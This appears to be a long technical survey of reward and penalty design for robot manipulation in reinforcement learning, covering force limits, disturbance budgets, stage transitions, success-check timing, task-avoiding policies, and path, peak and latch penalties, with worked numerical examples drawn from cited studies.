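An accumulated limit also depends on how often the software adds the force to the total. If it does so once per control step, a steady push of 50 N reaches a limit of 5,000 N after five seconds at 20 steps per second, but after one second at 100 steps per second. Speeding up the controller this much without changing the limit makes the limit five times as strict for steady contact.

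A separate limit on the force at any one moment would stop the largest blows. According to AI Habitat's *CONFIG KEYS*, a designer can end episodes on accumulated force, current force, or both. With a 500 N limit on current force, a 4,800 N blow would end the episode at once. A 499 N blow would still be penalized no more than a 200 N push under the Place formula, so the limit would only narrow the gap.

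### Budgets for the average episode

Ni (2023), in the supplement to the work on disturbance in ArmPointNav, gives the exact form of the zero budget mentioned earlier. Averaged over many episodes, this sum must be no greater than zero:

γ(d₁ − d₀) + γ²(d₂ − d₁) + … + γⁿ(dₙ − dₙ₋₁)

Here d is again the combined displacement of the non-target objects. The designer chooses the budget, and the algorithm sets λ during training. It alternates between changing the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost and changing λ itself. It raises λ when the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under.

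A budget of zero allows no displacement in any episode. As shown earlier, this sum equals the discounted final displacement plus a small penalty for the time objects spend out of place. Neither part can be negative, so the average is zero only if the sum is zero in every episode. Even moving a cup and putting it back exceeds the budget. During training, λ can rise but never fall.

A designer who wants the robot to be able to move obstacles therefore needs a positive budget. Suppose the budget is an average of 5 cm per episode, ignoring discounting for now. A policy that slides a chair 5 cm in every episode meets it, but so does one that moves nothing in 19 episodes out of 20 and pushes a pan of hot oil a metre across the kitchen in the other.

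Training also gives the policy little incentive to stay below the budget. While the average is under 5 cm, λ falls, which reduces the penalty for disturbance. If pushing things aside saves time, the policy will do more of it until the average returns to 5 cm. A fixed penalty applies to every centimetre, so it discourages disturbance even below 5 cm. The budget is therefore the amount of disturbance to expect, unless the robot can avoid disturbance without losing reward.

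Averaging can be reasonable if the cost is the price of repairing whatever the robot broke, because an owner might not mind whether the robot did €1 of damage in every episode or €20 in one out of 20. But displacement and force are poor substitutes for that price. Moving a chair 5 cm twenty times probably does no harm, while moving a hot pan one metre could burn someone, although the total distance is the same.

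Discounting loosens the budget further for late disturbances. With γ = 0.99, a one-metre push at step 10 counts as 0.90 m, and the same push at step 150 counts as 0.22 m. Under the 5 cm budget, the robot could make the early push in about 5.5% of episodes or the late one in about 22.6%.

Combining a budget with a cap has a similar effect. A designer might count at most 20 cm of displacement per episode so that a few extreme episodes don't dominate training. The one-metre push would then count as 20 cm. Without discounting, the robot could make that push in one episode out of four and stay within the budget, compared with one in 20 without the cap.

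## Penalties on speed and approach direction, and when and where penalties apply

Contact force and displacement can be penalized only after the robot has touched or moved something. Speed and approach direction can be measured earlier, so a designer can use them to discourage risky movements even when the robot hits nothing. But neither measures harm. A slow arm can push a vase off a table, and a well-aligned gripper can reach its target while the forearm sweeps away the glasses beside it. The designer also chooses when and where each penalty applies, and measurements outside those limits don't affect the reward, even if they are accurate.

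### How fast the robot and the object move

The simplest speed penalty is proportional to speed. In the drawer-opening skill that Gu and colleagues trained, the robot loses this amount at every step:

0.004 × (|v| + |ω|)

Here v and ω are the commands for driving and turning the robot's base, each between −1 and 1. Driving at full speed for 50 steps incurs a penalty of 0.2. At half speed, the same trip takes 100 steps at 0.002 each, which again totals 0.2. Before discounting, the penalty depends on the distance travelled, so slowing down does not reduce it. If the penalty used the square of the speed, the slower trip would incur half as much.

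For the gripper, some designers penalize changes in speed. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach around two pillars with this penalty:

0.03 × (‖aₜ‖ − ‖aₜ₋₁‖)²

The term ‖aₜ‖ is the length of the movement commanded at step t, where a length of 1 moves the gripper 5 cm. Hao left changes of direction out of the penalty so that the arm could steer freely around the pillars. The gripper therefore incurs no penalty for moving at constant full speed or for reversing without changing speed. Stopping abruptly from a speed of 1 incurs a penalty of 0.03.

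*Human-to-Robot Interaction* (Canh, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothness penalty that accounts for direction. It compares each joint command with the two before it, so a sudden reversal incurs twice the penalty of a sudden stop. A joint moving at constant speed in one direction incurs no penalty, however fast it moves.

Other terms measure the speed of the object. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), which trains two arms to handle an object together, penalizes unsupported motion:

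(1 − ρ) × max(v − 0.05, 0)²

Here v is the object's speed in metres per second, and ρ is 0 when the object moves without support. If an object slides 30 cm without support at 30 cm per second, with 20 steps per second, the penalty adds up to 1.25 before weighting. At 5 cm per second, the same slide takes six seconds and incurs no penalty. The slower object has a thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy, so it is less likely to break whatever it hits, but it ends up just as far from its starting point. When ρ is 1, the term disappears, so a robot could swing an object it is holding at any speed without incurring this penalty.

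Designers can also require objects to be nearly still before an episode counts as a success. *Whole-Body Dexterity* treats an object as settled when it moves at less than 0.12 m/s and turns at less than 1.5 radians (86 degrees) per second. A check like this does not reduce the reward during the episode.

### Which way the gripper points

A direction term usually compares the gripper's axis with the axis the designer wants. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) uses this reward while a robot approaches a handle:

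2 × exp(−3 × horizontal distance to the handle) × cos(angle between gripper and handle)

A perfectly aligned gripper directly above the handle earns 2.0 per step. The reward falls to 1.97 at 10 degrees of misalignment, 1.73 at 30 degrees and 1.0 at 60 degrees. Small errors therefore barely reduce the reward, which helps a robot that is still learning. The cosine is also the same whether the gripper leans 30 degrees to the left or right, even if a wine glass stands on only one side.

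A tilt limit works like a threshold. Canh and colleagues penalize the tilt of a held object only when it passes a set angle, to prevent unstable grasps. *RoboMorpher* (2026) applies a limit to the success check for a pushing task, in which the object's orientation must satisfy:

2 × arccos(|q|) / π < 0.05

The number q comes from a standard description of the rotation between the object and its target, and the limit is equivalent to 9 degrees. The lifting task in the same work does not limit tilt, so a robot could pass even if it lifted a full mug upside down.

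None of these terms measures how the rest of the arm moves. An arm with seven joints, such as the one in Hao's study, can swing its elbow while the gripper stays still. If the elbow is 20 cm from the line between shoulder and wrist, a quarter turn moves it 31 cm along an arc. The elbow may knock objects off a shelf while the gripper's speed stays at zero and its alignment stays perfect.

A reward for approach direction can also favour the wrong direction. The gentler policies in *ClutterDexGrasp* approached at an angle, so a reward for keeping the gripper vertical would have favoured the rougher approach.

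Some direction terms also reward speed. Canh and colleagues give the robot a bonus for moving the object towards its goal, equal to 0.8 × exp(s/λ − 1), where s is the object's speed in that direction and λ is a constant. The bonus is 0.8 per step at a speed of λ and 2.2 at twice that speed.

### A penalty that stops at the top of a pillar

Hao studied policies trained with a penalty that covered only part of the space. The arm had to reach goals behind two pillars, each 21 cm tall and 3 cm in radius. It received no information about the pillars, so it could learn about them only from the reward. Each step with the gripper inside a pillar's outline and no higher than its top counted as a collision and reduced the reward by 0.2. The pillars were not solid, so the gripper could pass through them and still reach the goal. A proximity penalty, limited to the same heights, began 8 cm from a pillar's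 surface and grew as the gripper moved closer.

A policy could avoid both penalties by lifting the gripper over the pillars. To discourage this, Hao added a penalty for height, where z is the gripper's height above the pillar tops in metres:

2 × (z/0.04 + (z/0.04)²)

At 1 cm above the pillar tops, the penalty subtracts 0.63 per step. At 4 cm it subtracts 4, nearly as much as the bonus of 5 for reaching the goal. The penalty applies at that height even where there is no pillar underneath.

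The trained policies never went over the pillars at any pillar size, even with two versions of the reward that had no height penalty. To see whether the policies were missing a better route, Hao scripted 75 paths over the pillars for each of 12 goals and scored the best collision-free ones. Without the height and proximity penalties, these paths had an average return of 2.24, compared with 3.27 for the learned policies, and took 11.3 steps instead of 9.8. Going over the pillars beat the learned route for only one to three of the 12 goals.

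The formula therefore had a gap that was rarely worth using, because all the goals were lower than the pillar tops and the gripper would have had to climb and then descend. Shorter pillars or higher goals could make the route over the top more worthwhile.

The sideways edge of the collision region had a much larger effect. Policies trained without the proximity penalty came within 9.6 mm of a pillar on average, and those trained with it came within 47.9 mm. Hao then tested both on thicker pillars without retraining them. When the pillar radius grew from 30 to 35 mm, the share of episodes that reached the goal without a collision fell from 92.5% to 69.3% without the penalty and stayed at 94.3% with it. At 55 mm, the share was 9.5% without the penalty and 89.4% with it.

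Raising the collision penalty was a poor substitute for the proximity penalty. With the collision penalty at 25 times its original size, the average clearance was still only 9.9 mm, and at 50 times it was 17.3 mm. A larger penalty inside the pillar does not directly reward staying away from the edge, just as a penalty above a force threshold does not reward pushing more gently below it. The proximity penalty does reward staying farther away, but at 47.9 mm the policies still lost about 0.24 per step rather than take a wider detour. Their paths were already about 19% longer.

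Hao's collision check also leaves out the arm behind the gripper. The forearm could pass through a pillar without penalty if the gripper stayed far enough away from it.

### Contacts that do not count

Gu and colleagues added a force penalty to their fridge-opening skill because faults in the simulator could otherwise let the robot pass into the fridge. They exempted contact between the gripper and the fridge, since the robot has to touch the fridge to open it. The robot loses 1 point if its other collision forces add up to more than 5,000 N.

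The exemption depends on which two bodies touch, so it covers a violent blow to the door as well as a steady pull. A narrower exemption could apply only to the handle, or only below a certain force.

Their drawer rules differ for opening and closing. The closing skill has almost all the opening skill's rules but lacks the 10 cm limit on movement in one step, so a robot can slam the drawer without failing. Under a rule that also applies to opening, the episode fails if a closed drawer opens again. A drawer counts as closed within 10 cm of its end position, so a rebound of more than 10 cm would fail. If the drawer stays closed, the slam passes even if it breaks glasses inside or hits fingers on the edge.

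When Shukla and colleagues rebuilt these tasks, they added the same 10,000 N limit on accumulated force to both opening and closing. This limits the force on the robot, not the speed of the drawer, so a light drawer might still close very fast without much force.

Designers can also set a different penalty for each type of contact. Canh and colleagues subtract 3 when the robot hits the ground or itself, and 1.5 when it hits an object. The episode also ends if the gripper hits the ground, but not if it hits an object. A robot that must hit one or the other therefore loses less reward by hitting an object. The penalty for each type is the same however hard the robot hits, as with BEHAVIOR's collision penalty.

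### When one phase gives way to the next

Many manipulation rewards change as the task progresses. In the structure *InterEvolve* (2026) describes, the designer divides the task into stages, such as approaching, grasping, carrying and releasing an object. Each stage has its own reward and a completion condition, and the program moves to the next stage when that condition holds. A penalty that belongs to only one stage stops when that stage ends. For example, a tilt penalty that applies only during the grasp leaves the robot free to tip a pan while carrying it.

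There are few clear cases of trained policies exploiting such a switch. The closest comes from Gu and colleagues, who examined an earlier reward for driving a robot to its workplace. Turning affects this reward only within 0.9 m of the goal, where the robot earns 0.25 for each radian it turns towards the correct orientation and loses 0.25 for each radian it turns away.

If the term applied everywhere, the penalty for turning away would cancel the reward for turning back, just as moving a vase and returning it cancels out under an undiscounted signed-change penalty. Because the term applies only inside the region, a robot can turn away without penalty before it enters. It then earns 0.25 × π, or 0.79, for turning round inside the region, while a robot that enters facing the right way earns nothing from the term.

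Gu and colleagues warn that the reward can therefore teach a robot to approach its target backwards, which is dangerous in a crowded kitchen if the cameras face forwards. They do not report how often this happens. The formula would also let a robot leave the region, turn away and come back to earn the 0.79 again, though they mention no policy that did so. They removed the term and found that the bonus for finishing in the correct orientation was enough.

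A stage can also end too early. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a learned reward with and without the component that recognises the current stage. Without it, the reward moved to the next stage before the robot had a secure grasp, which the paper calls "stage leakage". This was an error in the reward model, and the result does not show that a policy learned to trigger it.

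Penalties that begin with a new stage can keep a robot from entering it. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) explains that if a humanoid grasps a door handle before learning to turn it, it will incur penalties for high motor torque and contact force. The policy may then unlearn the grasp. The remedy was to start some training attempts in the later stage, so the robot could practise opening the door without first having to reach it.

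### An object that has not stopped moving

The timing of the final check matters most. Suppose a robot nudges a glass 4 cm, which starts it tipping over the edge of a counter, and then completes its task. If the episode ends before the glass falls, Ni and colleagues' displacement penalty is 0.6 before discounting. If the final check came after the glass had landed on the floor, 75 cm below, the penalty would be more than 11.

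A success check can fail in the same way. *ForceBench* (2026) distinguishes conditions on the final state from latched events, which count permanently once they have happened. In one of its tasks, a robot turns a tap and the final angle must lie within a 2.1-degree range, so passing through the correct angle earlier is not enough. In another, the robot succeeds as soon as it turns a knob past a certain point, even if the knob later turns back.

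*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 48 simulated scenes, requires a placed object to be moving at less than 0.08 m/s and turning at less than 1 radian per second. The program records success the first time all the conditions hold. A ball rolling towards the edge of a table at 0.07 m/s is within the speed limit. A bottle tilted almost to its balance point is also briefly within it, because the bottle moves slowly before it falls.

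Requiring the conditions to hold for several steps makes such accidents less likely to pass, but how much it helps depends on how long the period is and what the program checks during it. *RoboMorpher* requires a lifted object to stay up in a valid grasp for 15 consecutive physics steps, which is only 0.06 seconds at 250 steps per second, and restarts the count if any condition fails. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025) requires a placed object to stay within 10 cm of its goal for 10 steps, or about a second, but sets no speed limit.

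The table compares these rules with the rule Shukla and colleagues use for placing objects. The last column follows from the rules and does not describe observed behaviour.

| Rule | What must hold | For how long | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, placing | Object below 0.08 m/s and 1 rad/s | One moment | A ball rolling slowly towards an edge |
| *RoboMorpher*, lifting | Object raised at least 3 cm in a valid grasp | 0.06 s | An object that slips out just afterwards |
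| *Whole-Body Dexterity*, moving or holding | Object settled within 2 cm of its goal, with the required arms touching it | 10 or 25 steps | An object that falls when the arms let go |
| *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos*, placing | Object within 10 cm of its goal | About 1 s | An object crossing the area at nearly 20 cm/s |
| Shukla and colleagues, placing | Object released within 15 cm of its goal, robot still and back in its resting pose | One moment | An object still rolling near its goal |

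Shukla and colleagues' rest condition applies to the robot's arm and base, but not the object. An unstable object has some time to fall while the arm returns to its resting pose, but how much time depends on how fast the robot moves. They label an episode a "dubious success" if the object leaves the goal area after the robot has passed the check. As printed, their formula also limits speed in only one direction along each axis, so a base rolling backwards would count as still.

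Their results for picking up objects show that an episode can fail after it passes a success check. When they trained a separate policy for each object in a tidying task, 81.8% of episodes met the success condition at some point, but only 73.4% were still successful at the end. The robot succeeded and then exceeded the limit of 5,000 N on accumulated force in 8.1% of episodes, and succeeded and then dropped the object in only 0.2%. For one object, the success rate fell from 81.7% to 52.8%.

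A benchmark that stopped at the first success would have missed these later collisions. The policies may have controlled the arm badly once the task was complete, so the figures do not establish that they had learned to delay collisions until after the check. Policies that imitated demonstrations without such collisions succeeded and then exceeded the limit in only 1.5% of episodes.

In a task with several stages, a later stage can recheck an earlier placement. Gu and colleagues count an object as placed once the robot has released it within 15 cm of its goal, and they note that it may then fall off the table. In their tidying task, the robot moves five objects, and each new stage also requires the earlier objects to be in place, so the robot fails a later stage if the first object falls. No stage follows the placement of the fifth object, so it can fall without affecting the score.

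In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) check every release instead of waiting for the end of the episode. One of their rules is that any object the robot releases must eventually settle. They tested seven policies on household and tabletop tasks, using this rule and others, including rules on collisions and unstable grasps. In the household tasks, the policies broke the release rule about as often per opportunity as the collision rule. Successful episodes also contained violations. In tasks that involved plating or serving food, policies broke about 0.10 rules per opportunity in successful episodes, compared with 0.06 in all episodes.

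The word "eventually" needs a time limit and a definition of "settled", because a glass that rolls off the table also comes to rest on the floor. A fall from a 75 cm table takes about 0.4 seconds, so a one-second settling period would normally be long enough to detect a glass that is already falling. But a ball rolling at 0.07 m/s takes almost three seconds to reach an edge 20 cm away. At 20 steps per second, waiting that long would add about 60 steps to a 200-step episode. The designer can shorten the wait by ending it as soon as everything is still, provided the check includes the objects the robot was supposed to leave alone.

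## Avoiding the penalty by avoiding the task

A robot that stands still breaks nothing, so almost every penalty described so far is zero for it. Designers rely on the task reward to make moving worthwhile. But an untrained policy moves almost at random and knocks things over long before it completes a task, so it may learn to do as little as possible.

### Why stopping can score higher than carrying on

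In the ArmPointNav task, the robot earns 5 for picking up an object and 10 for delivering it. Suppose it has just picked up a mug. If it stops there, it gains and loses nothing more. If it carries on, its expected reward, ignoring discounting and the small rewards for progress, is:

10p − 15D

Here p is the probability that it delivers the mug, D is the expected displacement in metres that it causes on the way, and 15 is the penalty per metre.

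An untrained policy might deliver the mug in 5% of attempts and displace other objects by 20 cm on average. Carrying on is worth 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so training makes the robot more likely to stop. For a policy that delivers in 80% of attempts with the same displacement, carrying on is worth 8 − 3 = 5. Stopping and carrying on are worth the same at a delivery rate of 30%. However, a robot that stops after every pick-up gets no practice at delivering, so it may never reach that rate.

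Ni and colleagues saw this happen with agents that could end an episode by choosing a "done" action. They trained 20 agents from scratch with the disturbance penalty, five runs of each of four versions, and 16 of them succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes. These agents picked up the object in 94.1% of episodes and ended the episode about seven steps later. They had learned to collect the pick-up bonus and stop before the penalty could reduce it.

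A high pick-up rate with few deliveries can have causes other than a penalty. Ehsani and colleagues had earlier trained an agent without a penalty, using separate networks for pick-up and delivery. It picked up 91.6% of objects and delivered none, because the second network learned only from episodes that got past the pick-up. Ni and colleagues, however, had good evidence that the penalty lowered their agent's success rate. With the same design and amount of training, their basic version succeeded in 82.7% of episodes when trained without the penalty and 18.0% when trained with it from the start.

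Policies can also learn to collide when a collision ends the episode. In preliminary runs by Hao, a simulated arm had to reach around pillars, and a collision ended the episode. Without the proximity penalty, the policy collapsed during training until it collided in every episode. Hao did not analyze the cause, but the reward subtracted the distance to the goal and a fixed amount at every step, so a collision would have stopped these deductions. In the main experiments, Hao let episodes continue after a collision.

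### Policies that avoid contact

In a more extreme case, Huang and colleagues trained policies to press a block, using a 1-point task reward and a penalty on sudden rises in force. Without a curiosity reward, the policies learned not to touch anything.

The table shows what one fingertip would earn for reaching the required 5 N at different rates, before discounting. A hand that never touches the block earns 0.

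| Rise per step | Total penalty | Return, including the 1-point reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 5.0 | −4.0 |
| 2.5 N | 3.7 | −2.7 |
| 1 N | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 N | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A gentle press therefore earns a higher total reward than no contact, but a hand that moves at random is more likely to hit the block hard than to press it gently. Huang and colleagues explain that the policy incurs the penalty before it finds the reward, so it learns to avoid contact.

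Policies trained without the impact penalty also learned to avoid the fragile block, although a successful press earned 5 points, ten times what they lost by breaking it.

*Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) tested the effect of setting a collision penalty too high. A simulated arm had to press a button set in a box. Its reward at each step was 2.5 times the depth of the press, minus a penalty of 0.2 × tanh(F/20), where F is the largest force from hitting the rest of the box. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty cannot exceed 0.2. If the button moves 2 cm, pressing it fully earns 0.05 per step, and a 5 N collision with the box cancels nearly all of that.

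Braun and colleagues then increased the collision penalty significantly, though they do not say by how much. They trained policies with Domino, an existing method for finding different ways to do the same task. The policies stopped touching the button, and their returns fell to nearly zero.

Some policies avoided the task even at the original penalty. When the researchers added random noise to the arm's network to make it explore, the arm hit the box so often that the final policies tended not to press the button.

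### Training without the penalty first

To address this, Ni and colleagues trained the agent in two stages, first for 20 million steps with no disturbance penalty and then for another 25 million with it. The table compares this with other ways of using 45 million steps, with each result averaged over five runs. PPO-Lagrangian is the constrained method described earlier, which adjusts the penalty weight λ during training. The last column is the difference between the first two.

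| Training | Success | Success without disturbance | Success with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% | 47.2% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, λ starting at 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% | 15.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, λ starting at 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty, then penalty | 80.1% | 46.5% | 33.6% |

The earlier formula helps explain why this works. After the first stage, the agent succeeded in 73.3% of episodes, so continuing after the pick-up was worth at least 7.3 − 15D. That is better than stopping as long as the agent displaces other objects by less than about 49 cm on average, so the penalty can refine a policy that is already competent.

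The formula also suggests why PPO-Lagrangian did badly. With a zero budget, its λ never falls, so when λ starts at 15, the penalty is always at least as high as the fixed one, and no run learned the task. When λ starts at 1, the penalty for disturbance is low at first, which gives the policy some time to learn.

Constrained methods can also discourage a robot from entering situations that it could learn to handle safely. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows this with a two-decision problem. Translated to a kitchen, the first decision is whether to enter the room. Once inside, the robot either squeezes past a table and knocks over a glass, or goes round the table and earns a reward. The best policy always enters and goes round.

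A method that reduces cost as fast as possible will make the robot both enter less often and act more carefully inside. Wagner and colleagues prove that under one standard method, Constrained Policy Optimization, the probability of entering can never rise above its starting value in this problem. If the robot enters half the time at first, it can never earn more than half the available reward. Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, so the robot can still learn the safe route.

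Newer systems introduce penalties more gradually. *SEA-Nav* (2026) trains four-legged robots to cross cluttered spaces. Early in training, a collision rarely ends the episode, but it does so more often as the robot gets better at reaching its goal. Braun and colleagues instead first used a search program that tried whole arm movements, scored each from start to finish, and kept the best as examples for the policies to learn from. With the increased collision penalty, returns were lower than before, but all the policies pressed the button.

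The main drawback of Ni and colleagues' first stage is that the robot is free to break things for 20 million steps. This is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a real robot.

### Rewarding curiosity about the penalty

Huang and colleagues wanted a hand that was gentle during training too, so they kept the penalty from the start and added a reward for curiosity. Five small networks learn to predict the penalty for each action. When the penalty differs from their prediction, the policy earns a bonus, provided the penalty is small. The bonus and the penalty together come to:

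a × surprise + (1 − a) × penalty

Surprise measures how unexpected the penalty was, and the penalty is negative. The weight a is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones, so a light touch earns mostly the surprise reward and a hard blow incurs nearly the full penalty.

This addition restored learning on the pressing task, but two more general kinds of curiosity reward did not. If any unexpected movement is rewarded, the hand can collect the reward without touching the block.

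Part of the benefit may come from a weaker penalty. Even when the surprise reward is zero, the formula multiplies the penalty by 1 − a. If the curve for a has the same shape as the one for impact, with its midpoint at a penalty of 2, then a penalty of 1 counts as only 0.12, while a penalty of 5 keeps almost its full size. Huang and colleagues did not test this reduction without the surprise reward, so it is unclear how much curiosity contributed. They note that raising the midpoint makes the task easier to learn but makes impacts harder on average.

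Learning to predict disturbances is not enough on its own. Ni and colleagues' agents that learned to do so succeeded in only 1.4% of episodes when they trained with the penalty from the start. When they first trained without the penalty, agents with the same prediction task had the best results in the study, with 81.3% success and 47.1% without disturbance.

A penalty threshold is another way to keep a policy from becoming too cautious. *GentleHumanoid* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot to touch people and objects softly, penalizes a force only when it exceeds the safety limit by more than 10 N.

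### Evasion, poor exploration or a badly chosen weight

A robot that stops after the pick-up, or never touches the button, is useless, but it lowers the harm as well as the penalty. These policies were not evading their penalties, because the low penalties accurately reflected how little they had disturbed.

A policy may also do nothing because exploration failed to find a higher-scoring policy that does the task, or because the designer set the penalty so high that doing nothing scores best. To tell these two cases apart, an experimenter can take a policy that completes the task, from any source, and score it with the same reward.

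Ni and colleagues' two-stage agents allow a rough version of this test. They succeeded in 80.1% of episodes, so the delivery reward averaged about 8 per episode. In about a third of episodes, the agents succeeded but displaced objects by between a centimetre and a metre. Even if they had displaced objects by a full metre in all of these episodes, the penalty would average about 5 per episode. Before discounting, delivering would score higher than stopping unless the failed episodes also displaced objects by about a metre on average.

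The runs trained from scratch support the same conclusion. The basic version's five runs had a mean success rate of 18.0%, but the middle three averaged only 4.8%, so the best run must have succeeded in more than 70% of episodes. Since the same reward produced both a competent agent and several that stopped attempting the task, the failures seem to come from poor exploration.

The no-contact policies also missed a higher-scoring behavior, since a gentle press scores above zero and Huang and colleagues' curious policies learned to make one. Under Braun and colleagues' increased penalty, the policies that started from good examples pressed the button and earned much higher returns, so pressing was still worthwhile, although Braun and colleagues describe the penalty as a misspecified reward.

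Stopping would be optimal if the robot could not deliver the mug without displacing other objects by more than 67 cm, because the penalty would then exceed the delivery reward of 10. With a penalty weight ten times as large, the threshold would be 7 cm. Better exploration would not help in such a case, and the designer would have to lower the weight or give the robot a way to cause less disturbance.

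A cost budget can be too strict in the same way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a single budget of 20 to six simulated tasks. On two of them, Push and Button, returns fell to near zero for all four methods tested, yet most of these policies still used up the budget, with costs of about 20. Because all four methods failed on the same tasks, the budget is a more likely cause than bad luck in training, although the methods could share a weakness in how they explore.

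A moderate safety weight can reduce harm without making the policy avoid the task. *ContactRL* (2025) trained a robot arm to make contact with people. When rewarded only for reaching the target, the arm exceeded 50 N in 52% of attempts. Adding a reward for safe force cut this to 13% without slowing the arm, but with a safety weight of 2 the arm moved too cautiously.

### Why low cost must be reported with progress

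The safety figures in the last column of the earlier table can be misleading on their own. Agents trained with the penalty from the start succeeded but caused a disturbance in 7.5% of episodes, compared with 33.6% for the two-stage agents, so they appear more than four times as safe. PPO-Lagrangian with λ starting at 15 has a perfect score because it never delivered anything.

The same problem appears in simulated driving. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), policies drove a race car around a track with barriers. None completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across six groups of policies, average cost correlated with distance travelled (0.978) and net progress (0.991), so the lowest-cost policies were largely the ones that had moved least. Two groups account for much of this pattern. The other four travelled similar distances, but their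 costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

In heavy traffic, a reward based on camera images reduced the share of episodes with very high collision costs from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the share with no cost and almost no return rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. This increase of 23 percentage points is larger than the 12-point fall in very high-cost episodes, so inactivity could explain the whole improvement. Average return also rose, however, and Tetteh and Fleming conclude only that less active driving may partly explain the improvement.

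One solution is to report a single rate for safe success, such as success without disturbance. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports a similar "safe goal rate" and warns against comparing it across different sets of constraints. Even a perfect policy scores zero if the forbidden area blocks every path to the goal.

A combined rate also doesn't show why a robot fails. A robot that gives up in nine episodes out of ten and one that always delivers but knocks something over nine times out of ten could both score 10%. The first needs more practice at the task or a lower penalty, while the second needs to disturb less. Their overall success rates would differ, at about 10% and 100%. Explaining a low success rate also requires knowing how far the robot got. Ni and colleagues could identify early stopping because they also measured how often their agents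 picked up the object and how soon afterwards they ended the episode.

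## Penalties that remember the path, constraints and motion filters

A robot that moves a vase can cancel most of the displacement penalty by putting it back, because the reward code stores only the vase's starting position. If the code also stores information about the vase's path, putting it back no longer erases the penalty. Designers can also limit a policy's expected cost during training, or add a filter that corrects dangerous movements while the robot works.

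### Path length, peaks and latches

Three kinds of penalty keep a record of what happened before the final check:

- A path-length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every metre a non-target object travels, in any direction.
- A peak penalty is proportional to the largest displacement, or the largest force, in the episode.
- A latched penalty subtracts a fixed amount once an event has happened, such as an object moving more than 1 cm, and nothing the robot does later can cancel it.

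The table shows what each would record for a vase.

| What the robot does to the vase | Final displacement | Path length | Peak displacement | Latch at 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it 0.3 m and leaves it | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | On |
| Moves it 0.3 m and returns it | 0 | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | On |
| Does the same three times | 0 | 1.8 m | 0.3 m | On |
| Moves it 0.3 m, then drags it in a full circle around its starting point | 0.3 m | 2.2 m | 0.3 m | On |
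| Squeezes it in place until it cracks | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |

The penalties need different amounts of memory. To penalise path length, the code compares an object's position with its position one step earlier, so it doesn't need the starting position. The policy needs no extra information, because the penalty for moving an object another centimetre doesn't depend on how far it has already moved.

With a peak penalty, the penalty for a movement depends on earlier movements. At each step the code subtracts λ times any rise above the previous peak, and without discounting these penalties sum to λ times the final peak. The code must store the starting position and the peak so far. The policy should also receive the peak, because without it the policy can't distinguish movements that would still be penalized from those that wouldn't. A latch needs one stored yes-or-no value for each event, which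 the policy should also receive.

### Making restoration worthwhile

As shown earlier, a path-length penalty on its own discourages tidying up. Adding a penalty on final displacement can correct this. Let α be the penalty per metre of path and β the penalty per metre of final displacement. Without discounting, the totals are:

- 0.6α if the robot returns the vase
- 0.3α + 0.3β if the robot leaves it

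Returning the vase incurs a smaller penalty than leaving it displaced only if β is larger than α. With α = 5 and β = 15, the robot loses 3 for returning the vase and 6 for leaving it. With the weights swapped, it loses 9 for returning it and still 6 for leaving it.

If the code subtracts the β term only at the end of the episode, discounting means β must be larger before returning the vase lowers the total penalty. Suppose the robot moves the vase at step 10 and could return it at step 30 of a 200-step episode, with γ = 0.99. The return trip would add 0.22α to the discounted penalty and remove only 0.04β, so β would have to be more than 5.5 times α. The signed-change formula that Ni and colleagues used avoids this problem because it reduces the penalty when the robot returns the vase. Both terms are then discounted equally, so β again only has to exceed α.

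The combination penalizes moving an object even if the robot returns it to where it started. At α = 5, dragging the vase in a circle adds 9.4 to the penalty, and pushing a glass in tiny steps is penalized as much as one long push. But the robot also loses 3 for gently moving an empty cup aside and back, which harms nobody. In a crowded cabinet, where the robot has to move several objects to reach its target, such losses could exceed the reward for the task.

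Simulation noise is another difficulty. If 20 objects each jitter by 0.1 mm per step, their combined path length reaches 0.4 m after 200 steps, even if the robot has touched nothing. A threshold on movement per step would remove the noise, but the policy could then avoid the penalty again by moving objects slowly.

### What a peak leaves free

With a peak penalty, the worst moment counts in full, whereas an average can dilute it across many harmless steps. But after a peak, any smaller force adds no penalty. If a robot loses 0.1 reward per newton of peak force, a 30 N knock reduces its reward by 3, and ten later knocks of 25 N don't reduce it further.

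A single peak for the whole room can also hide one object's disturbance behind another's. If the robot moves a vase 0.3 m, returns it, and then pushes a glass 0.25 m, the peak combined displacement stays at 0.3 m, so pushing the glass adds no penalty. Storing a separate peak for each object would penalize that push, but the robot could still move the vase up to 0.3 m again without further penalty. A peak penalty also gives the robot no reason to return the vase, because returning it doesn't lower the peak.

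The same weakness is worse with a latch. If the robot accidentally trips an object's latch at step 10, it can push that object around for the next 190 steps without further penalty. Ending the episode when the latch trips would prevent this, but Hao's preliminary runs suggested that a policy may then learn to collide to avoid later penalties.

### The closest approach so far

*ClutterDexGrasp* contains a peak penalty of this kind. The factor that scales down its reward depends on the closest the hand has come to any non-target object during the whole episode, according to *ClutterDexGrasp*. The reward at each step is:

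(grasping reward + reward for being near the target) × (1 − e^(−αm))

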